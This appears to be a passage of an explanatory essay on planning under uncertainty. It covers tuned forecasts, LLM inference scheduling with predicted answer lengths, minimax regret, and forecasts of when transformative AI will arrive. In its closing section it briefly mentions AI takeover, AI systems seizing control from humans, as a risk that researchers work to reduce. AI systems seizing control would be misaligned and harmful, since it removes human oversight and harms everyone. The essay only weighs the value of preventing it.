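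Powell and Ghadimi (2022), in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, tested the idea on a battery connected to a wind farm, the grid and a group of electricity users. New forecasts arrived every hour. The planner multiplied each forecast by an adjustable factor, which depended on how many hours ahead the forecast was, and then solved an ordinary deterministic planning problem. A search procedure found good factors by simulating the whole system many times. Every factor would be 1 if forecasts were perfect, but when errors were large, the best factors ranged from 0 to 2. In most runs, the tuned plans did 20 to 50% better than the plan with every factor set to 1.

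Tuning still uses the distribution. The simulator has to produce good and bad outcomes with realistic frequencies, so the planner needs the same knowledge as for a stochastic program. Powell and Ghadimi accept this, and call tuning a form of stochastic optimisation. With tuning, however, the planner does the difficult calculation once, in advance, and the daily plan stays quick to solve.

A tuned margin also depends on which corrections can be made later. In the stocking problem, the best order is 1.48 times mean demand without a reorder and 0.74 times mean demand with one, for the same demand distribution. A seller who tuned the margin before the supplier offered late deliveries would have to tune it again.

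Powell complains that studies of stochastic programming never compare it with a tuned deterministic plan. The British grid study made this comparison by tuning the reserve, and stochastic planning still did slightly better. Powell and Ghadimi compared their tuned battery plan only with an untuned one, so their experiment shows that tuning is worthwhile, but not that it beats stochastic programming.

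Tuning can matter more than replanning. In *Robust Rule-Based Sizing and Control of Batteries for Peak Shaving Applications*, Nespoli and Medici used year-long records from real meters to test controllers for batteries meant to reduce customers' highest draw from the grid. Simple rules tuned over many possible outcomes performed better than model predictive control with a single forecast.

### Decisions that cannot wait for the next plan

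Replanning is useful only if the planner can still act on the new forecast. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, and in a year the firm will learn whether it is worth 180 or 40, with equal probability. A firm that plans on the mean value of 110 expects to gain 10 whether it builds now or later, so it sees no reason to wait. A firm that waits, and builds only if the news is good, gains 40 on average. Building now therefore loses the first firm an average of 30 compared with waiting. If it could resell the factory for 90 after bad news, it would gain 35 on average, and the loss would fall to 5.

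Corrections also help less when delivery takes a long time. Suppose half of the customers who find the shop out of stock won't wait for the reorder. A missing unit then costs 5.5 on average, the quantile level rises to 0.73, and the best first order returns to 200. The guaranteed order of 50 now loses 187.5 a day instead of 75. Ordering the mean of 135 loses about as much as before, because 135 lies between the old best order and the new one.

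Frequent revision can fail even when new information keeps arriving. Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, studied firms that use a plan based on average future arrivals to accept or reject each booking irrevocably. They found that revising the plan frequently generally leaves a loss of the same order as never revising it. Either way, the loss grows with the square root of scale, so it doubles when capacity and the length of the selling period both quadruple. Revising at a few well-chosen times, and applying thresholds to the probability of accepting each kind of customer, keeps the loss below a fixed amount however large the business is. For firms that set prices instead, *Constant Regret Re-solving Heuristics for Price-based Revenue Management* (2020) proves that revising in every period keeps the loss below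 a fixed amount, except when the initial stock is at certain critical levels.

Sometimes the planner has to pay in advance for the ability to revise. Suppose all customers are willing to wait, and the supplier offers late deliveries at 5 a unit, but only to shops that pay a fee of 50 each morning. The best plan is to pay the fee and order 100, for an expected profit of 850. A seller who treats demand as certain to be 135 expects never to need a late delivery, so declines and earns 685. The seller who wants the best guaranteed profit also declines, because on the quietest days the fee would reduce profit from 400 to 350.

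The supplier's offer therefore raises the loss from 65 to 165 for the seller who plans on the mean, and from 350 to 450 for the seller who plans for the worst case. Planning again every morning doesn't help either seller, because with the same forecast and rule they refuse the offer each time.

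## What do computer schedulers gain from predicting a distribution of job lengths?

A computer scheduler decides which waiting job to run next, usually without knowing how long any of them will take. Running short jobs first keeps the average wait low. Suppose one job takes 10 minutes and another takes 1. If the long job goes first, they finish after 10 and 11 minutes, an average of 10.5. If the short job goes first, they finish after 1 and 11 minutes, an average of 6.

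Each job adds its length to the wait of every job behind it, so a scheduler that runs one job at a time and aims for a low average finishing time needs only the mean length of each job. The rest of the distribution matters more when jobs have deadlines or share memory.

Underestimating a job's length usually does more harm than overestimating it. A one-hour job mistaken for a one-minute job can delay every job behind it by an hour, while overestimating a one-minute job as an hour long mostly delays that job alone.

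### Deadlines on shared clusters

Companies and laboratories run many jobs on shared clusters of computers. Some have deadlines, while others should simply finish soon. *3Sigma* (2018) analyses records from three cluster environments and finds that even leading predictors were wrong by a factor of two or more for 8% to 23% of jobs. Schedulers at the time reduced the run times of similar past jobs to one number, such as the mean or median, whereas the 3Sigma scheduler plans with the whole distribution.

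For example, suppose a job that takes exactly 15 minutes is due in half an hour. Another job, with no deadline, took 10 minutes on nine past runs and 60 on the tenth. Its mean is also 15 minutes, so a scheduler that uses means calculates that both jobs will fit in the half hour, and may run the one without a deadline first. The job with the deadline would then be late one time in ten. A scheduler that uses the distribution can avoid this risk by running the job with the deadline first.

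In experiments on workloads based on the same records, 3Sigma missed fewer deadlines and completed more useful work than a leading scheduler that used point estimates. It also finished jobs without deadlines at least as quickly. Overall, 3Sigma performed almost as well as a scheduler with a hypothetical perfect predictor, so better forecasts could have added little once it used the distribution.

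Running a few of a job's tasks can sometimes predict its length better than past run times do. *The Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (2021) compares 3Sigma, which uses past run times, with a scheduler that runs a few of a job's own tasks first and uses their times to predict the rest. 3Sigma had larger prediction errors and put more jobs in the wrong priority queue, so it performed worse overall. Kuchnik, Park and colleagues (2019), in *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical*, warn that a lack of varied data can lead to poorly designed predictors.

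### Why the length of an answer is random

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The answer ends when the software draws a special end marker, so the length of the answer to the same prompt can vary from run to run.

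*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measures how much the length of answers to the same prompt varies, using 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations. For an average prompt, one answer in ten was more than 4.6 times as long as the median answer, and one in a hundred was more than 10.8 times as long.

The paper also explains why very long answers are fairly common. If every answer had the same chance p of ending at each token, it would exceed n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, about 6 answers in 1,000 would exceed 100 tokens, and practically none would exceed 1,000. But p depends on what the model has begun to write, and is close to zero in the middle of a block of code. The chance of a long answer is therefore an average of (1 − p)ⁿ over different values of p, and the smallest values contribute most of it.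 If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is 1/(n + 1), so an answer is only about ten times less likely to exceed 1,000 tokens than 100.

Long answers also matter more in some workloads than in others. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) plots answer lengths for two sets of requests, and very long answers are much less prominent in one set than in the other.

### Adding a penalty for the tail

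The scheduler in the 2026 paper, called TIE for "tail inflated expectation", predicts a distribution of lengths from each prompt. It then runs the requests with the lowest scores first, where

score = mean length + β · (mean length in the longest tenth of cases).

The second term is a conditional value at risk. The weight β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows, because a long answer then delays more requests. A request's score also falls by 10% for every 30 seconds it waits, so that the scheduler does not postpone long requests forever.

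For example, suppose request A always needs 300 tokens, while request B needs 150 nine times in ten and 1,500 otherwise. B has a mean of 285, so a scheduler that ranks by means runs B first. With β = 0.1, A scores 330 and B scores 435, so TIE runs A first. If the server handles one request at a time and the probabilities are right, running A first is a small mistake that delays the average finish by the time it takes to write 7.5 tokens. But if B's chance of a long answer is really 15%, its mean is about 353, and running A first makes the average finish earlier by the time it takes to write about 26 tokens. The paper justifies the penalty by such errors in the predicted distribution, which is never exactly right.

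The main test used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and real chat prompts arriving at 100 a second. The table gives the average delay per token, which is a request's total delay divided by the length of its answer. SSJF predicts one length for each request, and LTR predicts only how the requests rank by length.

| Scheduler | Average delay per token |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | about 3.2 s |
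| SSJF | 1.95 s |
| LTR | 1.55 s |
| Mean of TIE's distribution | 0.75 s |
| Mean plus tail penalty, β fixed at 0.1 | 0.72 s |
| TIE | 0.67 s |
| TIE with a log-normal distribution | 1.63 s |

TIE cut delay by a factor of 2.31 compared with LTR, but ranking requests by the mean alone achieved 91% of that reduction. Most of the benefit of predicting a distribution therefore came from a better single number for ranking each request.

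The choice of distribution mattered far more than the tail penalty. TIE uses a log-t distribution, which passed a standard test of fit for 91% of prompts. The log-normal distribution passed for only 60% because it gives very long answers too little probability. With the log-normal, the scheduler did slightly worse than LTR, which uses no distribution.

Errors in the predicted spread also increased the delay. When the researchers changed the spread parameter by 10%, the delay rose to 0.77 seconds, which more than cancelled the gain from the tail penalty. A 30% change raised it to 1.05 seconds, and a 70% change to 1.66 seconds.

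The schedulers' training data also differed. Each had 900,000 answers, but SSJF and LTR had one answer to each of 900,000 prompts, while TIE had 20 answers to each of 45,000. Retraining the other two on TIE's data increased their delays to 2.31 and 2.42 seconds. TIE needs a lot of data with several answers per prompt. With ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts, its delay was 2.26 seconds, longer than that of either SSJF or LTR trained on their usual data.

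The length of a single answer is a noisy estimate of a prompt's typical answer length, so some of TIE's advantage may come from having repeated answers. A closer comparison would train a point predictor on the average length of each prompt's 20 answers. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) similarly constructs its training targets from repeated answers, without assuming a family of distributions.

TIE's lead was also smaller in 26 other combinations of model and dataset, where the better rival's delay was 1.2 to 1.9 times as long as TIE's. The measure favours running short requests first, because a one-minute delay counts as 6 seconds per token for a 10-token answer but only 0.1 seconds per token for a 600-token answer.

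The paper also tested TIE on generating training data, where nobody is waiting for a particular answer. Given 10,000 prompts, TIE produced the first 3,000 answers in 98 seconds, while LTR took 140. A scheduler can do well on this test by leaving long answers until later, so the result doesn't show that TIE would finish all 10,000 sooner.

Another scheduler, TRAIL, updates its prediction of the remaining length after every token and can interrupt an answer that looks likely to be long. It did slightly better than TIE at up to 40 requests a second. At 60 or more, it did much worse, because interrupted answers were removed from memory and the server had to repeat work.

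### Planning on the upper or the lower bound

A language-model server can write many answers at once if they fit in its memory. Each answer needs memory for its prompt and for every token written so far, so its memory use grows until it is finished. If memory runs out, the server has to cancel an answer and start it again later. But if the server reserves too much memory for each answer, it can write only a few at once.

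Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, studied schedulers that know only a range for each answer's length, with no probabilities. They compared two rules:

- The cautious rule reserves enough memory for the upper end of the range, so it never has to cancel an answer.
- The revising rule assumes the lower end. When memory is about to run out, it cancels the answers with the smallest assumed lengths and raises each one's assumed length to the number of tokens already written. It starts waiting requests in order of assumed length, so long answers gradually move back in the queue.

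In their example, five requests have prompts of one token and answers of between one and four tokens, and memory holds ten tokens. Suppose all the answers turn out to have one token. The cautious rule reserves five tokens of memory for each request and runs two at a time, so the requests finish after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps. The revising rule reserves two tokens for each request and finishes all five after one step. If the answers had four tokens instead, the revising rule would run short of memory after the first step and have to cancel two requests.

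Chen and colleagues compare each rule with a scheduler that knows every length in advance. The cautious rule can do very badly by this standard. Suppose 2,500 answers have one token and 100 have ten, memory holds ten tokens, and prompts take up no space. The cautious rule reserves all the memory for each answer, so it runs them one at a time in random order, and an answer finishes after about 1,750 steps on average. The scheduler that knows the lengths runs the short answers ten at a time and then the long ones, for an average of about 150 steps, about a twelfth of the cautious rule's average.

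Chen and colleagues state an even higher figure. If the upper end of the range is r times the lower end, their theorem says that the worst-case ratio is at least

r(1 + √r) / 2,

which is 20.8 when r is 10. However, the example in their proof doesn't support this number. It uses a mix of two lengths, as above, and their own expression for the ratio gives about 4.7 for the mix they chose and at most 11.7 for any other. They also give an upper limit of r(1 + r) / 2, or 55.

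The revising rule's worst-case ratio grows only with the logarithm of r. For a server with very large memory, the paper's numerical estimate of this ratio is about 1.75 when r is 10, and each doubling of r adds about 0.18. The paper also proves that no rule has a better worst case in this setting unless it is given the true lengths.

A scheduler can do better if it knows which lengths are possible. If it knows that every answer has either one token or ten, it can stop each answer after one token and leave the unfinished ones until the end. This rule uses only the possible lengths, not their probabilities, and takes at most 1.06 times as long as a schedule chosen with hindsight, compared with a limit of 1.45 for the revising rule.

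Chen and colleagues then simulated up to 2,000 real chat requests, with answers of 1 to 883 tokens and a median of 43. When the only prediction was that each answer had between 1 and 1,000 tokens, the revising rule was nearly as fast as a rule given the true lengths in advance, and the cautious rule was much slower. Correctly predicting which of ten 100-token ranges each answer fell in almost halved the cautious rule's delay. In a third simulation, each predicted range extended the same percentage above and below the true length. Both rules did well at 10%, but only the revising rule did well at 95% and 99%.

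The third simulation was easier for the revising rule than the wide ranges suggest, because every lower bound was the same fraction of the true length. Sorting by lower bound therefore put the requests in exact order of true length. The simulation that gave every request the same range is better evidence that the rule works with poor forecasts.

Chen and colleagues also assume that a cancelled answer will have the same length when the server restarts it. This is true if the model always chooses the most probable token. If the software draws tokens at random, the new answer may be shorter, so the number of tokens written before the cancellation is not a reliable lower bound on its length.

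### Cheaper predictors and unfamiliar requests

Predicting a length takes computing time that the server could spend generating answers. TIE's predictor has about 185 million parameters and reads every prompt separately from the main model. *LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) returns to predicting a single length and uses a much simpler method. The main model has to process the prompt anyway, and LEAP applies a linear formula with 4,097 parameters to the output of one of that model's layers. This calculation runs on the CPU while the GPU keeps working.

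Yan and colleagues tested the predictors on shared ChatGPT conversations, with all prediction costs included.

| Predictor | Average delay per token |
|---|---|
| None (first come, first served) | 251 ms |
| TRAIL | 107 ms |
| TIE | 78 ms |
| SSJF | 76 ms |
| LTR | 76 ms |
| LEAP | 64 ms |

TIE's predictor did no better here than the two methods it had beaten in the earlier paper. Every predictor fed the same scheduling rule this time, so the comparison tests TIE's forecasts but not its original scheduler. The figures come from single runs, so the small differences between TIE, SSJF and LTR may be due to chance. The amount of training data may also have affected the results. All the methods used the same split between training and test requests, and LEAP needed only 2,880 requests for training.

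Like TIE, LEAP learned from repeated answers to the same prompts. LEAP outperformed TIE, so a scheduler can use such data well without predicting a distribution.

A more accurate forecast can still make the server slower if the extra calculations take more time than the better job order saves. This happened when Yan and colleagues updated predictions while the model was writing. For LEAP, the average error fell from 155 to 142 tokens, but the average response time rose by 9%. For TRAIL, the error fell from 245 to 167 tokens, and the response time rose by 13%.

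Predictors also have to handle requests unlike those in their training data. Yan and colleagues trained each predictor on general chat and simulated its use on mathematics problems and non-English requests. LEAP can adapt by adjusting its formula after every eight completed answers, using their true lengths. The table shows average response times at the higher of two load levels, excluding the time taken by prediction.

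| Predictor | Non-English requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (first come, first served) | 227 s | 149 s |
| SSJF | 253 s | 127 s |
| LTR | 197 s | 119 s |
| TIE | 190 s | 118 s |
| LEAP, fixed | 181 s | 101 s |
| LEAP, adapting | 161 s | 94 s |

On non-English requests, scheduling with SSJF's forecasts was worse than scheduling without forecasts. TIE was slightly better than LTR in both columns, but on non-English requests, LEAP saved much more time by adapting to the new requests than TIE saved over LTR.

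People who need long answers wait longer under the methods that achieve these lower averages. Yan and colleagues found that the response time exceeded by one request in twenty was higher under TIE and both versions of LEAP than under first come, first served. An operator who has promised a maximum wait might therefore prefer to serve requests in the order they arrive, even though the average wait would be longer.

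## What if the probabilities themselves are disputed?

A computer scheduler can check its forecasts against thousands of completed requests, but many planners have no comparable record. For example, British energy planners don't know whether homes in 2040 will use hydrogen or electric heat pumps. The answer depends on government policy, technology and public attitudes. Anderson and Zachary (2022) see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to these outcomes in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*.

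In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows why the difference matters. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can justify this, because preferring the known urn when red wins implies that the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red, and preferring it when black wins implies the same for black, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Maxmin expected utility allows both preferences because it lets people consider a range of probabilities.

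### Disputes that more data can't settle

Sampling errors shrink as records accumulate, but some doubts, which economists call identification problems, remain however many records there are. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) says they are often more serious than sampling error.

Suppose the shop in the stocking problem has always ordered 100 units and recorded only its sales. It sells 50 units on three days in ten and sells out on the other seven. The chance that demand exceeds 100 could then be anything from 0 to 0.7. The shop should order more if that chance is above 0.2. To narrow the range, it would have to order more for a while, because further sales records from ordering 100 units would not help.

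Medical records don't show what would have happened to patients under a different treatment. If 60% of patients receive a treatment and half of them survive, the survival rate if everyone received it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Manski shows how an assumption can narrow such a range. For example, if the records of three clinicians' patients give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, and the true survival rate is the same for all three groups, that rate must lie between 50% and 60%. This conclusion is only as credible as the assumption that the groups have the same survival rate.

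### Averaging the rival forecasts

A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each rival forecast and averages the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose two analysts disagree about demand in the stocking problem. One gives demands of 50, 100, 200 and 400 the probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Order | Expected profit, low forecast | Expected profit, high forecast | Average of the two |
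|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 750 | 625 |
| 200 | 400 | 1,150 | 775 |
| 400 | 0 | 1,350 | 675 |

One analyst would order 100 and the other 400, but a seller who trusts them equally should order 200. The seller doesn't need exact weights, because 200 is the best order whenever the high forecast gets between 20% and 67% of the weight.

Manski objects that planners may not find any such weights credible. He also criticises the common practice in climate science of combining the results of several dozen groups' models into a single projection. Researchers do this because nobody has found a reliable way to rank the models, and partly because the average projection has been more accurate than the models are on average. But that greater accuracy follows from algebra when errors are squared. If two models predict warming of 2 and 4 degrees and the truth is 2, their squared errors are 0 and 4, an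 average of 2. The average prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1, which is lower than that average but higher than the error of the model that was exactly right.

This criticism applies to averaging the predictions, which produces a point forecast. A Bayesian who gave each model a 50% chance of being right would still plan for both 2 and 4 degrees.

### Minimising the greatest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a way to choose without probabilities. The rule minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best decision in hindsight, which in the stocking problem means ordering 330. The table compares this order with others, and its last column uses the original probabilities.

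| Order | Greatest regret | Demand at which it occurs | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,800 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 400 | 650 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 400 | 750 |
| 330 | 560 | 50 and 400 | 620 |
| 400 | 700 | 50 | 550 |

Ordering 330 limits regret to 560 but earns 130 less on average than ordering 200.

Minimax regret has an advantage over minimising the highest cost when one scenario is a disaster under every plan. A planner who minimises the highest cost will choose whichever plan does slightly better in the disaster, even if it costs far more in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives the disaster little influence if the choice of plan hardly matters there. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the highest cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax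 regret to 0.329. A planner who knew the probabilities would average 0.325, so minimax regret lost very little in these problems.

The planner still has to decide which scenarios to include. In the stocking problem, only the demands of 50 and 400 determine the order. If the planner dismissed a demand of 400 as impossible, the order would fall from 330 to 170. If the highest demand were 4,000 instead of 400, the order would rise to 3,210, and the planner would lose an average of 2,260 a day under the original probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice when a plan consists of n continuously adjustable quantities. They warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

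A planner can also apply the rule to forecasts instead of outcomes. Using the two analysts' forecasts above, the seller compares each order's expected profit under each forecast with the best expected profit possible under that forecast. An order of about 233 keeps the shortfall to 167 whichever analyst is right. This is much closer to the Bayesian order of 200 than to 330, because neither analyst treats extreme demands as certain.

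*Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) derives forecasts of this kind for cases where several distributions fit the data equally well. For a yes-or-no outcome, only the lowest and highest credible probabilities matter. Suppose the fruit grower from the earlier example, who can pay 25 to avoid a frost loss of 100, consults ten forecasters. Nine put the chance of frost at 10%, and one puts it at 60%. If the nine are right, paying for protection wastes 15 on average. If the tenth is right, going without it loses an extra 35 on average. Protection is therefore the minimax-regret choice. A Bayesian who trusted all ten equally would use a probability of 15% and go without protection.

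### Options that nobody chooses

Adding an option can change the minimax-regret choice even if the planner rejects the new option. Suppose the seller could run a festival stall instead of the shop, earning 3,700 if demand is 400 and nothing otherwise. The stall's greatest regret is 1,600, at a demand of 200, so the seller turns it down. But the stall raises the best possible profit at a demand of 400 from 3,200 to 3,700, which increases the regret of every small order. The seller now orders 380 instead of 330, even though the shop and its customers haven't changed.

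Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three independent projects. The rule selects only the second project when all three are available, but selects the first and second together when the third is not. A firm could exploit this when bidding for public contracts. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single cheapest in some scenario can win if someone adds a suitable decoy. They report that National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which parts of Britain's electricity network to reinforce, so this is a practical concern.

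They also prove that the problem is hard to avoid. With at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant options must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A defender of minimax regret can reply that the available options should matter, since a planner may have to answer for missed opportunities. This reply is stronger when the rejected options were real opportunities than when a bidder invented one of them.

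### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed an approach called robust decision making. Planners simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in most of these futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

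In the stocking problem, suppose a profit is acceptable if it is at least half of what the seller could have earned with hindsight. Orders from 100 to 150 meet this standard unless demand is 400, and orders from 200 to 300 meet it unless demand is 50. No order meets it at all four demands. But if the seller can reorder missing units at 5 each, a first order of 100 meets it at all four.

If reordering is impossible, the seller has to decide which failure to risk. An order of 200 does better on average than an order of 150 if the chance that demand reaches 200 is above one in five, so the analysts can argue about that one probability instead of the whole distribution. The standard of half is itself a judgement. If a third were enough, every order from 134 to 183 would be acceptable.

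### When will transformative AI arrive?

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the worldwide rate of technological progress. People who want to reduce its dangers have to choose careers and projects without knowing when it will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that they should plan for a wide distribution of arrival dates, because well-informed experts disagree and most are very uncertain themselves.

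One of his examples is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of early dates, for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Because the forecast is skewed, no single number describes it well. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

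Ord suggests that a mixture of three experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast, which is the Bayesian approach. His own median for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He applies this distribution to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A writer who was certain that transformative AI would arrive in four years would never start the book.

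Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved much earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November 2026, a group that includes Kokotajlo predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

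The main reason was new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. A surprise like this is a reason to make the distribution wider as well as earlier, though one surprise doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated.

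The group's forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Someone choosing a career therefore has to account separately for the chance that governments or companies slow it down.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. For some decisions, this disagreement doesn't matter. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if such AI arrives by then, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both should support it. If it prevents a loss of only 4, the threshold is 25%, and only Kokotajlo should support it. Averaging their estimates would give at least 30%, which is enough to justify the precaution. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world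 needs a workable plan in either case.

### Is a master's degree worth two years?

*Timelines to what? A proposal* (2026), from the newsletter Multiplier, considers someone who wants to work on AI policy and can either start in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

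Suppose the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033, and work counts only if it is done before it arrives. If we use the median as a point forecast, starting immediately gives seven years of work. Taking the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also makes seven, so the two options tie.

With a distribution over dates, the degree is barely worthwhile. It takes two years away from work and adds 40% to the value of work in the eight years from 2029 to 2036, which is equivalent to 3.2 extra years. It is therefore worthwhile if a year of work in that later period is, on average, at least 62.5% as likely to come before transformative AI as a year of work in 2027 or 2028. Under the point forecast, work from 2034 to 2036 has no value, although there is up to a 50% chance that it would still come in time.

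Minimax regret instead favors starting work immediately, because that choice has the smaller maximum regret. A student loses two years of useful work if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, while someone without the degree loses the equivalent of only 1.2 years if it arrives after 2036.

The Multiplier post then questions whether the arrival date is the right thing to forecast, because many of the most important decisions about AI may come after it arrives. It therefore uses a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when those decisions will happen. The post also gives extra weight to early work because fewer people are working on the problem now, and because work is easier to target when the leading companies, politicians and technical methods are already known.

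| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight on work in that period | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weights, the student gives up 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is more clearly the better choice than before. With the weights, the student gives up 44 points and gains only 17, so starting work immediately is much better.

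The result depends almost entirely on the weight of 3 given to early work. The degree stops being worthwhile once early work counts more than 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036. The post's author adapted the weights from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be completely wrong. However, a true weight of 2 would lead to the same decision.

### Does work count for more if AI comes soon?

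Several researchers use the same argument to recommend concentrating on early dates in general. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that later dates have advantages too. There would be more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem. The value of preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, also depends on how well the future would go afterwards:

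value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover.

Two researchers at Forethought estimated the second factor for fully automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. One gave 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future. The absolute values differ greatly, but both rate 2035 highest, about 30–50% above 2027. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

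Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend very large sums usefully within a year or two. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a small group from seizing power, focus on dates at least ten years away. Forethought's researchers call these estimates rough and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The note is more convincing as an argument against using one weight for every kind of work. A weight of 3 might suit an experienced researcher but be far too high for a donor.

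### Plans that work for any date

A community can spread its efforts across possible arrival dates more easily than one person can. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much. He recommends that some of them start organisations, build research fields or train students, which take years to produce results. The Multiplier post expresses less concern about the current balance and suggests it may be close to what its weighted figures imply.

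Other writers look for plans that don't depend on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a good plan must allow for it arriving in 2027 and include a fallback in case the crucial events come later. Such a plan can't commit all resources to one year or wait for forecasters to agree.

It may also rule out every existing plan. Mowshowitz has seen none that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concludes that the world needs more time. Slowing AI development would change the arrival date, which the calculations above assume the planner cannot affect. To compare a slowdown with other plans, a planner would need forecasts of the date with and without the slowdown.
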